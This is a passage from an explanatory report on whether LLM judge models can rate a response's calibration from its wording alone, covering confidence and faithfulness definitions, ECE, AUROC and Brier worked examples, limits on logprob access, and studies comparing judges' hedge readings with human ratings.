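# Can a judge model rate how well calibrated a response is from its wording alone?

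## Expressed confidence, calibration and judge models

A judge model is a language model that developers prompt to score another model's output. Developers use judges to grade more answers than people could read. One quality they ask judges about is calibration, which is roughly whether an answer sounds as sure as it should.

A model asked "When was Barack Obama born?" might answer "It was probably 1961." A judge model then receives the question, the answer and an instruction to rate the answer's calibration from 1 to 10. The judge has the word "probably", which weakens the claim, but it doesn't have the probabilities the answering model gave to 1961 and other years, or the answers that model would give if asked again. The prompt doesn't include the right year, although the judge's training data may have (Obama was born on 4 August 1961). The judge also lacks the model's other answers containing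 "probably", so it can't count how many of them were right. If the judge returns a 7, that number could mean several different things, and distinguishing them takes five terms.

### Five terms

*Expressed confidence* is how sure a response appears from its hedges, its tone or a stated number, which is a confidence figure the model writes when asked, such as "80%". A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens or grades a claim, such as "probably" or "I think". "It was 1961" has higher expressed confidence than "It was probably 1961", even if the same model could have produced either. Strictly, expressed confidence belongs to a claim and not to a whole response. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) gives the example of a response that calls Obama an American politician without a hedge, then hedges his birth year twice: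 "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure."

*Intrinsic confidence* is the answering model's own certainty about a claim, meaning a statistical property of its output rather than a feeling. If a model answers 1961 in 12 of 20 fresh attempts, its intrinsic confidence in 1961 is about 0.6, whether its written answer uses the word "probably" or "certainly".

*Calibration* is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are correct, measured over many answers. If a model rates each of 100 answers as 70% likely to be correct and 70 of them are, those answers are calibrated, regardless of how consistently the model would repeat them.

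*Faithfulness* is agreement between expressed confidence and intrinsic confidence, whether or not the answer is correct. A model that produces 1961 on every attempt but writes "I'm really not sure, maybe 1961" has given an unfaithful answer, even if the year is right. Yona and colleagues (2024) measure faithfulness as one minus the average gap between expressed and intrinsic confidence across the claims in a response. Both needless and missing hedges lower the score.

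*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a model that assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because a user can't tell from the score which answers to doubt.

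Faithfulness and calibration are the two properties most easily confused. A thought experiment in the 2024 paper, about a model that learned falsehoods from conspiracy channels, shows the difference. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the model learned 100 claims there, of which 20 are true, and would repeat every one on every attempt. If it asserts all 100 without hedging, it is perfectly faithful, because its full expressed confidence matches its full intrinsic confidence. It is also badly calibrated, because only a fifth of the claims are true. If it instead adds "there's perhaps a 20% chance that" to each claim, the set becomes perfectly calibrated, but every answer understates the model's own certainty, giving a faithfulness score of 0.2.

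The field's terminology adds to the confusion. Two papers from 2026, *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* and *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, use "faithful calibration" for what this report calls faithfulness, and both distinguish it from calibration in the traditional sense. If a judge prompt uses the word "calibration" without defining it, the judge could reasonably interpret it in either sense.

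### Token probabilities, repeated sampling and judges

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. As Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the software then draws the next token from them. With logits written as $z$, the probability of token $i$ is

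$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the only candidates were "1961" with a logit of 2 and "1962" with a logit of 1, their token probabilities would be 0.73 and 0.27. Services that report these figures usually give the logarithm, called the log probability or logprob, so 0.73 appears as −0.31 and certainty as 0. A token probability describes the next piece of text, not the claim as a whole. A model that might equally well begin with "August" (for "August 1961") gives "1961" a lower probability, even if it would give the same year either way. Logprobs can also vary between identical requests. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, the logprobs fluctuated around an average.

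Repeated sampling instead estimates a model's confidence by comparing its answers. Because the model samples each token, the same question can produce different answers on different runs, and the spread of those answers is evidence of how confident the model is. To assess an answer, Yona and colleagues (2024) sampled 20 more answers to the same question and checked whether each contradicted the original. "August 4, 1961" does not contradict "1961", but "1962" and "Probably 1955" contradict both. A claim's sampling consistency is the share of repeated answers that do not contradict it, so 5 contradictions in 20 answers give 0.75. The method needs only text from the service, but it needs a lot of it. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) consider the computation required to be the method's main practical drawback.

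The judge model is an ordinary language model with a special prompt, and it writes its score as text. The 2024 study used Google's Gemini Ultra, which was prompted to extract each claim from an answer and give it a decisiveness score, a number from 0 to 1 for how likely the claim seemed, "judged solely based on the provided answer". The prompt set the scale with examples about which episode of a television series contained a certain event. An answer beginning "I think" earned 0.8, while an answer that left open two episodes produced two claims at 0.5 each. The prompt doesn't mention calibration or whether the confidence is deserved. A judge that rates calibration from 1 to 10 works the same way but has a more demanding instruction.

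### Why many services withhold token probabilities

An evaluator who wanted to give the judge more than wording might start with token probabilities, but many commercial models do not provide them. They were once more widely available. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option that returned the log probability of every output token and a few likely alternatives. Its current guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, tells developers to leave the option out because the models do not support it. The earlier *Using GPT-6* allowed it only with reasoning effort set to "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in that family, did not have. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page lists requests for logprobs as "Ignored".

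Google's support for log probabilities is less clear. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports that the native Gemini interface didn't provide them but that Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, did. A single developer reported in the forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that neither route returned them for Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, though the older 2.5 Flash still did. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned log probabilities on request. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights on their own machine can get them directly.

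The usual explanation for limiting access to token probabilities is fear of copying. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) defines distillation as a process in which a second model learns to replicate the knowledge and capabilities of a first by training on its outputs. If the next word is "1961", the full probabilities also show how plausible every alternative was, which gives the second model much more to learn from than the bare answer. O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* presents the providers' argument that the risk of distillation grows with the amount of information the interface returns, but objects that developers lose one of their best signals of a model's uncertainty. OpenAI and Google also changed their interfaces after Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, that outputs such as logprobs could reveal a model's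 internals.

Concern about copying may not fully explain the restriction. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pages list it without explaining it, and OpenAI removes logprobs together with temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's sampling is and discloses nothing by itself. Whatever the reason, an evaluator working with these models often has little more than the text.

### Calibration and discrimination on ten answers

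Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. In the form that Tao and colleagues use,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

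where $n$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of groups, $|B_m|$ the number of answers in group $m$, and acc and conf the share correct and the average confidence in that group. Zero is perfect.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. In five answers it writes "almost certainly", which readers take as a 0.9 probability of being right, and four of these are right. In the other five it writes "I think", which readers take as 0.8, and one is right.

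| Wording | Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "almost certainly" | 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| "I think" | 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35. Calibration is poor because the answers in one group sound 80% sure but are mostly wrong.

The wording still carries useful information, because the answers with "almost certainly" are much more often right than the answers with "I think". AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here there are five correct and five incorrect answers, which makes 25 pairs:

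- In 16 pairs the correct answer has 0.9 and the incorrect one 0.8, which is the right order.
- In 8 pairs both answers have the same confidence, so they count as 4.
- In 1 pair the correct answer has 0.8 and the incorrect one 0.9, which counts as nothing.

The AUROC is (16 + 4) / 25 = 0.80. Yona and colleagues (2026) reviewed published results on realistic factual questions and found that most AUROCs fell between 0.70 and 0.85. So these ten answers have respectable discrimination but poor calibration.

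The two measures give different results because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. If readers took "almost certainly" as 0.8 and "I think" as 0.2, the ECE would fall to zero and the AUROC would stay at 0.80. If the model instead used "it's fifty-fifty" for all ten answers, the ECE would again be zero, since half are right, but the AUROC would drop to 0.5.

Real models produce figures much like the invented ones. Tao and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to hedge when uncertain, asked it short factual questions from the SimpleQA test, and used a small model built for the purpose to convert the wording of its answers into confidence scores. The AUROC was 0.808 and the ECE was 0.342. The two figures cover slightly different sets of answers, because the researchers counted refusals as zero confidence for the AUROC but excluded them from the ECE.

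### One answer or many

Calibration is a property of a set of answers. For the single answer "It was probably 1961", the share correct can only be 1 or 0, so reading "probably" as 0.7 gives an ECE of 0.3 if the year is right and 0.7 if it is wrong. A flat "It was 1961" would have scored better if the year is right. This score measures how one guess turned out, not whether "probably" was the right word. That depends on how often the model is right when it writes "probably", so the same sentence can appear in a well-calibrated set or a badly calibrated one. Yona and colleagues (2026) call calibration "an aggregate property" and contrast it with faithfulness, which applies to each answer separately.

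ECE also depends on the question set. With the same hedging instruction, GPT-5-mini's ECE was 0.342 on SimpleQA but 0.211 on NQ-Open, a collection of questions that people had typed into a search engine. The model gets about 20% of SimpleQA questions right and nearly 60% of NQ-Open questions, so a similar tone matches its accuracy much better on NQ-Open. AUROC, however, was worse on NQ-Open, at 0.602 compared with 0.808 on SimpleQA. The way answers are grouped by confidence can also change ECE. If equal numbers of answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.3, and 60% of each group are correct, keeping the groups separate gives an ECE of 0.3. Pooling them gives an ECE of 0, because the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.6.

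The judge that gave "It was probably 1961" a 7 out of 10 may therefore have been answering any of three questions:

1. How confident does the response sound? The 7 is then a reading of the word "probably", a measure of expressed confidence.
2. Does that confidence match the answering model's own uncertainty? The 7 is then a verdict on faithfulness, and the thing to compare it with is the model's token probabilities or its repeated answers.
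3. Does that confidence match the chance that the answer is right? The 7 is then a verdict on calibration, and the thing to compare it with is the share of correct answers among many that sound equally sure.

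## What the wording can and cannot determine

A judge can tell how confident a response sounds by reading it. Whether that confidence is right depends on facts that the wording may not contain. For calibration, the argument runs as follows:

1. Calibration depends on expressed confidence and correctness together.
2. The wording supplies only the expressed confidence.
3. Two models can express the same confidence in the same words and still be right at different rates.
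4. Therefore no score based on the wording alone can separate a calibrated model from a miscalibrated one.

Calibration by definition involves both confidence and correctness, and this definition is older than language models. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, applied it to weather forecasters, comparing the chances of rain they gave with how often it rained. The standard measures for language models likewise require a confidence score and a correctness judgment for every answer, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*.

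### Two models that both write "probably"

Suppose models A and B each answer 100 questions about dates. Every answer has the form "It was probably 1961", and the model chooses the year. Readers take "probably" to mean a 0.7 chance of being right.

| Model | Hedge | Confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "probably" | 0.7 | 70 of 100 | 0 |
| B | "probably" | 0.7 | 40 of 100 | 0.3 |

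Each model has only one level of confidence, so the gap is also its ECE. A is perfectly calibrated and B is badly overconfident, but a judge that relies on the hedge must give them the same rating. Its safest estimate of the ECE would be 0.15, which is wrong by 0.15 for both models. A larger judge or an average of many ratings wouldn't help, because the input is the same in both cases.

If A and B use "the same words", their accuracy can differ only if they gave different years or were asked different questions. If they gave different years, the difference is in the text, but only a judge that knows the right years can use it. If they were asked different questions, their responses could be identical word for word. The argument is therefore conclusive for a judge that relies on hedges and tone, or that sees responses without the questions. It is weaker for a judge that has the question and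 knows something about the subject.

In practice, the accuracy of answers containing the same hedge varies even within one model, so model B could be model A answering harder questions. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) measured how often answers containing a given hedge were correct, using seven models and seven question sets on subjects such as law, medicine and school mathematics. Across question sets, the accuracy for a hedge had a standard deviation of about 23% of its mean, averaged over hedges and models. If answers with a particular hedge were right 70% of the time on average, that would be a standard deviation of 16 percentage points.

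### The same argument for faithfulness

Faithfulness compares expressed confidence with intrinsic confidence, and again the wording supplies only one of the two. This time the example needs no differences in the questions or the answers. Suppose models C and D are both asked when Obama was born, and both write "It was probably 1961." An evaluator then samples 20 more answers from each. Six of C's contradict 1961, and twelve of D's do, so their intrinsic confidence is 0.7 and 0.4. With "probably" read as 0.7, the formula from Yona and colleagues gives

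$$\text{C: } 1 - |0.7 - 0.7| = 1 \qquad\qquad \text{D: } 1 - |0.7 - 0.4| = 0.7$$

A judge given the question and the answer receives the same input in both cases. Knowing Obama's birthday doesn't help, because both answers are correct. The argument is therefore stronger for faithfulness than for calibration. A judge can use its own knowledge of the world to make up for missing correctness data, but no fact about Obama reveals how often D would output 1962.

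The judge could still make an educated guess. Obama's birth year is so widely published that most models would repeat it every time, so "probably" likely understates a model's certainty. This guess is reasonable for language models in general, but a judge relying on it would give C and D the same rating.

### What a judge has besides the hedges

Most judges see the question as well as the response, and they can use knowledge from their own training. The argument is therefore weakest where it claims that a judge has only expressed confidence to go on. In several kinds of cases, the question and this knowledge are enough to assess, at least partly, whether the confidence is right.

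**The judge may know the answer.** A judge that knows Obama was born in 1961 can mark "It was almost certainly 1962" as overconfident. With enough knowledge, it could check all 200 answers, count 70 correct for A and 40 for B, and calculate both calibration errors exactly. Without knowing the answers, it could still notice that a question is obscure and expect the response to express more doubt.

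However, the rating then depends on the judge's knowledge as much as on the response. Suppose the judge shares 30 of B's 60 mistakes and grades everything else correctly. It will count 70 correct answers instead of 40 and rate B as perfectly calibrated. Shared mistakes are plausible when the judge and the answering model have learned from similar text, but how much they affect ratings has to be measured.

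**The question can determine the right confidence.** *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) discusses a card game in which the player wins unless the card dealt from a shuffled deck is a diamond, so the right confidence in a win is 75%. A judge can reject "The player will certainly win" before anyone turns the card over, and it should accept "The player will probably win" even if the card is a diamond. The same is true of questions about a fair coin and prompts that state a probability.

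The rule behind these cases is the philosopher David Lewis's "Principal Principle". In Dawid's summary, someone who learns that the chance of an event is 0.6, and learns nothing else, should be 60% confident in it. The rule doesn't apply if the answering model has already looked up the result of the coin toss. Certainty is then appropriate, and a judge without a record of the search will wrongly mark the response down.

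The judge can determine less about calibration when an event is unknowable. Nobody can know today who will win the 2050 football World Cup, so "Certainly Brazil" is overconfident even if Brazil goes on to win. But this only lets the judge rule out very high confidence, not determine whether Brazil's chance is nearer 5% or 15%. The judge also can't assess faithfulness from any of these questions, since the odds in a card game don't show what the model would answer on another attempt.

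**The response may contradict itself.** A careful reader can catch this without any outside information. For example, "It was definitely 1961, though I'm not sure of the year" expresses both certainty and doubt about the same fact. A response that gives 1961 an 80% chance and 1962 a 40% chance is inconsistent because the two add up to more than 100%. A response is also inconsistent if it cites two conflicting records, offers no reason to prefer either, and calls its conclusion certain.

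Passing this check is weak evidence of calibration, though. In a comment published with Dawid's 1982 paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane describes a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. Those beliefs are consistent with one another, but they would prove wrong within days. Dawid proves in the paper that a forecaster who obeys the laws of probability, and who learns each outcome before making the next forecast, must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. A model's assurance that its confidence is well calibrated is therefore weak evidence without a record of results.

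**The model being rated may use its hedges consistently.** Suppose developers trained it to write "probably" only when its answers are right about 70% of the time, and "I think" only when they are right about half the time. Its wording would then be informative even if people don't normally use the words that way. Anyone with a table showing how often the model was right when it used each hedge could convert the hedge in each answer into a probability.

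Liu and colleagues tested how well such tables work for existing models. They built each table from part of a question set, then applied it to another part of that set and to different sets. The average calibration error was about 8 percentage points within the same set and about 18 on a different one. Asking the models to state numbers instead gave an error of about 17 points, so the hedge tables did better only on questions from the set they were built from.

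The pattern is similar when the table predicts intrinsic confidence. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan tested 13 models on 11 datasets. Across models, the average error ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 when the table came from the same dataset and from 0.12 to 0.29 when it came from another. These experiments used ordinary models prompted to hedge, so they don't show what training for consistency could achieve.

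Even with perfect consistency, the judge could not rate calibration from the response alone, because the response does not include the table. If A had been through such training and B hadn't, both would still write "It was probably 1961." The judge would need to be told which model wrote the answer and how that model uses "probably."

### Scoring a single response

Judges usually rate one response at a time, but calibration is a property of many responses. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that the probability of an event that happens only once can't be measured directly, and this includes the probability that a particular answer is right. The usual substitute is the success rate in a group of similar cases, but every case belongs to many groups, which can have different success rates. Suppose 50 of model A's 100 questions were about presidents and 50 about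 film producers, and it got 45 and 25 of them right. Over all 100 answers, "probably" matches the 70% success rate exactly. But the model sounds too unsure about presidents, where it is right 90% of the time, and too sure about film producers, where it is right 50% of the time.

Whether a statement is well calibrated depends on the set of cases used to assess it, which philosophers call the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that this isn't really a problem, because people can choose a prediction method that is calibrated on the sets they care about. That is a sensible answer for someone choosing a forecasting method, but a judge with a single response and no stated set of cases can't apply it. "It was probably 1961" could count as well calibrated, too cautious or too bold, depending on the set.

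A single response can still receive a score once someone knows whether it was right. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the best-known method for rain forecasts. In the form now common for outcomes that either happen or don't, the Brier score of one forecast is

$$(p - y)^2$$

where $p$ is the confidence and $y$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Lower is better. With "probably" read as 0.7, "It was probably 1961" scores 0.09 if the year is right and 0.49 if it is wrong. A flat "It was 1961", read as 1, scores 0 or 1.

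On any one question that turns out well, then, the flat answer beats the hedged one. The score becomes fair over many answers. If answers of a certain kind are right with frequency $q$, the average score for a model that always expresses confidence $p$ is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $p$, so the model gets its lowest average score by setting its confidence equal to its actual success rate. Model A averages 0.21 with "probably" and would average 0.30 if it dropped the hedge. Model B averages 0.33 and could average 0.24 by expressing a confidence of 0.4. The 0.09 difference is the square of its calibration gap. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, told forecasters that they would fool only themselves by claiming more certainty than their skill justified.

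The Brier score also rewards discrimination, which makes it stricter than ECE. In Brier's example of ten real forecasts, it rained on three of the occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19 on his original scale, which runs from 0 to 2 because it counts the errors for both rain and no rain. A forecaster who had said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated on those ten occasions but would have scored a worse 0.42. Knowing more answers does not guarantee a good score either. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) applied the Brier score to the numerical confidence that 15 models stated on 200 questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

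None of this helps a judge that has only the wording, because the formula needs $y$. If the judge supplies $y$ from its own knowledge, its mistakes about $y$ will affect the score.

### Would token probabilities settle it?

Giving the judge the answering model's token probabilities would help, mainly with rating faithfulness. But these probabilities have limits too, so missing data is only part of the difficulty in rating calibration.

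A model assigns token probabilities to pieces of text, and the same claim can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model is asked when Obama was born, and it gives the complete answer "1961" a probability of 0.4, "August 1961" 0.3, "August 4, 1961" 0.2 and "1962" 0.1. The first three answers all put his birth in 1961, so the model gives that claim a probability of 0.9. A judge that saw only the 0.4 would conclude that "Obama was almost certainly born in 1961" was much too strong.

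Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, found that the wording of an answer can reverse a model's apparent choice. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" had the higher probability, because the new spelling is rare. Measuring the model's confidence in the claim requires adding up the probabilities of every phrasing that means the same thing, or estimating the total by sampling.

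Further training can also change how well a model's probabilities match its accuracy. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers per question from a wide range of models, grouped the answers by meaning and compared the largest group's share with how often it was correct. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. Many models trained further as assistants were not, and most of those were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version trained on example answers were fairly well calibrated. After that version was trained with Direct Preference Optimization, a method that teaches a model to favor the preferred answer in each of many pairs, it was clearly miscalibrated.

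Nakkiran and colleagues propose that base models are calibrated because text prediction penalizes misplaced confidence. If a model puts 70% on answers that are right only 60% of the time, it could predict its training text better by lowering the 70%, so training tends to close the gap. Training on preferences applies no such pressure. Reasoning before answering can also disrupt calibration, but by making models underconfident rather than overconfident. When base models worked through school mathematics problems step by step, their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples.

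Finally, a model's probability for a claim is not evidence that the claim is true. Suppose the judge had perfect access to A and B, and both put exactly 0.7 on every year they name. The judge could confirm that "probably" accurately describes each model's confidence. It still couldn't tell that A is right 70 times and B only 40, because the two models' probabilities match, just as their wording did.

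Yona and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between training and evaluation. A language model is trained to predict text but then tested on facts, whereas a conventional classifier is trained on the same kind of labels that are later used to test its confidence.

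## How closely judge models' readings match human readings

The examples so far have assumed that a judge reads "probably" as about 0.7, as people do. Several studies have tested this by comparing judges' decisiveness scores with human ratings. The two are close on standard phrases such as "highly likely" but differ more on longer and more varied text. Most of the tests check only whether a judge ranks responses correctly by confidence, but rating calibration also requires getting the level of confidence right.

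### How a judge arrives at a decisiveness score

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, used Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, with two prompts. With the first, the judge extracts the claims from an answer. With the second, it reads scored example sentences and then scores each claim from 0 to 1. The examples are its only guide to whether "possibly" should score 0.3 or 0.6. The earlier setup by Yona and colleagues combined extraction and scoring in one prompt.

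The two setups also ask for different things. Yona and colleagues define decisiveness as the probability that a reader would give a claim after seeing only the question and the response:

$$\text{dec}(A) = \Pr[A \text{ is true} \mid R, Q]$$

where $A$ is the claim, $R$ the response and $Q$ the question. Their prompt accordingly asks how likely the claim seems. The *MetaFaith* prompt asks how assertive the statement is. It draws on instructions that Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, wrote for human raters. They describe an assertive statement as one that uses clear, decisive language, so "This is certainly the case" is more assertive than "This might be the case".

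The two questions lead to similar scores for "It was probably 1961" but different scores for "There is little chance that Obama was born in 1962". The second sentence is forceful, so its assertiveness is high, but it gives the claim that he was born in 1962 a probability of only about 0.1. That probability also depends on how the judge phrases the claim. If the judge extracts "Obama was not born in 1962", the probability becomes about 0.9.

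Measuring calibration or faithfulness requires the probability that a response gives a claim, because accuracy and sampling consistency are also about whether a particular claim holds. If a judge scored the 1962 claim at 0.9 because the sentence was forceful, the answering model would look badly overconfident about a date it had rejected.

The scored examples make the assertiveness prompt closer to a request for probability ratings. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) includes a version adapted from MetaFaith's. Its examples score a sentence with "probably" at 0.689, one with "about even" at 0.506 and one beginning "We doubt" at 0.224. The prompt also ranks "chances are slight" as more assertive than "highly unlikely". This is strange as a ranking of forcefulness, but it is correct by probability because people take "highly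 unlikely" to mean a smaller chance.

The two meanings are easily mixed up. For example, the prompt gives a score of 0.129 to a sentence saying there is little chance that anyone other than the novelist José María Arguedas directed *Mata*. A reader would conclude from this firm wording that Arguedas almost certainly was the director, so the low score fits only the claim that somebody else directed it.

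Refusals cause a larger disagreement. With Yona and colleagues' prompt, the judge lists no claim for an answer that avoids the question and scores it 1.0. With Gani and colleagues' version, "not enough information" also scores 1.0. This makes some sense as a measure of assertiveness, since "I don't know" can be a firm statement. But Tao and colleagues told their human annotators to give 0 to "I'm sorry, but I can't definitively answer that." A judge and a person could therefore both follow their instructions and differ by the full length of the scale. Yona and colleagues exclude refusals from their faithfulness scores, so the convention is harmless there, but an evaluator who averaged decisiveness over all responses would give the highest possible score to a model that refuses everything.

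### Short answers with standard hedges

Most tests on short answers rely on a survey by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider, in which more than 120 people gave the probability they attach to phrases such as "highly likely" and "we doubt". In the first of these tests, Yona and colleagues rewrote 100 model answers so that each included a hedge. The judge's average score for each hedge generally agreed with the range of answers people gave in the survey.

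Liu and colleagues made the test harder in *MetaFaith*. They rewrote 300 answers to questions from PopQA, a set that includes many obscure people and works, and compared the judge's score for each answer with the average human rating of its hedge. They used the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The best combination of judge and prompt reached 0.665, compared with 0.210 for Yona and colleagues' setup.

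The choice of examples may explain part of the difference. The scores in the earlier prompt's examples run from 0.5 to 1, but many of the survey's phrases, such as "unlikely" and "little chance", mean much less than 0.5 to most people. A judge without a low example has to guess how to score them. The 0.665 is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried seven judge models with several prompts and chose the combination that did best on these tests.

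Gani and colleagues report a much higher correlation of 0.884. They ran the same kind of test, with 300 short factual answers and hedges from the same survey, but used the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash and scored 20 texts in each prompt. Their appendix shows that batching made little difference for this model, which reached 0.872 on texts scored one at a time. The newer model therefore seems to account for most of the improvement over MetaFaith, although the answers and perhaps the prompt also differed. For the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, however, batching raised the correlation from 0.436 to 0.827. Scoring 20 texts together may help a weaker judge use the scale consistently.

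The test is also easy, because each text is short and contains a hedge from the survey, and the prompt's examples include four of the survey's phrases with scores close to the human values. On longer texts without these advantages, the same judge reached only 0.629. The study then used this judge to score the steps in models' reasoning, a type of text neither test covered.

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* provides the best evidence that judges can match the level of human readings, not just their order. Liu and Cohan collected 110 sentences for each of 16 survey phrases, scored them with Gemini 2.0 Flash and MetaFaith's prompt, and averaged the scores for each phrase. Here are seven of the phrases, with the range that covers the middle half of human answers.

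| Hedge | Judge's average | Human median | Middle half of readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "highly unlikely" | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05–0.10 |
| "unlikely" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10–0.30 |
| "probably not" | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.15–0.30 |
| "about even" | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50–0.50 |
| "probably" | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.60–0.75 |
| "we believe" | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65–0.85 |
| "highly likely" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80–0.95 |

Across all 16 phrases, the average gap between the judge and the human median is about 0.03, and the largest is 0.08, for "probably not". So on average, this judge reads "probably" as roughly 0.7. But an average over 110 sentences can be accurate even if many of the individual scores are wrong, and those errors can't average out when the judge gives a single response one score.

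### Longer texts

Much of what models write is longer than one hedged sentence. Ghafouri and colleagues built a dataset of 800 texts from five sources: arguments from a persuasion study, newspaper comments, posts from a Reddit debating forum, Llama 3 8B's assessments of political statements, and sentences about scientific findings. Three expert coders and eleven others rated the texts' assertiveness from 0 to 10.

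The coders did not fully agree with one another. The correlation between each coder's ratings and the average rating ranged from 0.495 to 0.813, with a mean of about 0.7. A judge model with a correlation of 0.7 would therefore be about as close to the average rating as a typical coder.

The best judges almost reach it. MetaFaith's judge had a correlation of 0.680 with the average ratings. When Liu and Cohan ran eight judges on the same texts, the results were:

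| Judge model | Pearson correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.680 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.649 |
| GPT-4o | 0.639 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.617 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.599 |
| GPT-5 | 0.554 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.514 |

Newer and stronger models were not reliably better judges. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.0 Flash beat its successors. The comparison favors Gemini 2.0 Flash, because the MetaFaith team had selected that model and the prompt together, partly using these texts. But Liu and Cohan tried other prompts for each judge and found no substantial difference.

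Whether a correlation of 0.680 is good enough depends on the purpose. It compares well with the correlation for a single human coder. Each coder's own ratings presumably counted toward the average, which would raise the coders' correlations slightly. But the judge's scores account for only about 46% of the variation in the average human rating (0.680² ≈ 0.46).

Training a judge on human ratings can help, but the benefit may not carry over to new kinds of text. Ghafouri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on part of their dataset and more than halved the error of earlier methods. The fine-tuned model's mean squared error was about 0.72 on other texts from the same five sources, but averaged about 1.08 when they trained it on four sources and tested it on the fifth.

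### The survey of 467 readers

Ghafouri and colleagues next compared their fine-tuned judge's readings with the public's. The texts came from a fact-checking task in which GPT-4 classified political statements as true or false and explained why. GPT-4o then rewrote each explanation in a less assertive and a more assertive version of similar length. They told GPT-4o to write the assertive version like a confident CEO addressing a company, and the unassertive one as if the topic were unfamiliar, suggesting possibilities instead of facts.

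The 467 respondents, a cross-section of the US population, each rated four explanations from 0 to 10, which gave 1,868 ratings. The researchers compared these ratings with the judge's scores using Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rank orders agree. They also compared both sets of scores with GPT-4's "internal certainty" about its classification.

| Comparison | All texts | Low assertiveness | Medium | High |
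|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and human ratings | 0.593 | 0.048 | 0.400 | 0.372 |
| Internal certainty and judge | 0.054 | −0.017 | 0.140 | 0.197 |
| Internal certainty and human ratings | 0.145 | 0.080 | 0.194 | 0.219 |

The paper's main text gives 0.55 and 0.064 for the first two overall figures, but those are the Pearson values from its appendix.

The overall correlation of 0.593 between the judge's and people's ratings makes the judge look better than it is, because the researchers deliberately created three levels of assertiveness. A judge that gave 0.3 to every unassertive text, 0.6 to every medium one and 0.9 to every assertive one would produce scores that rise with the human ratings across the whole set, even though it couldn't distinguish between two texts at the same level.

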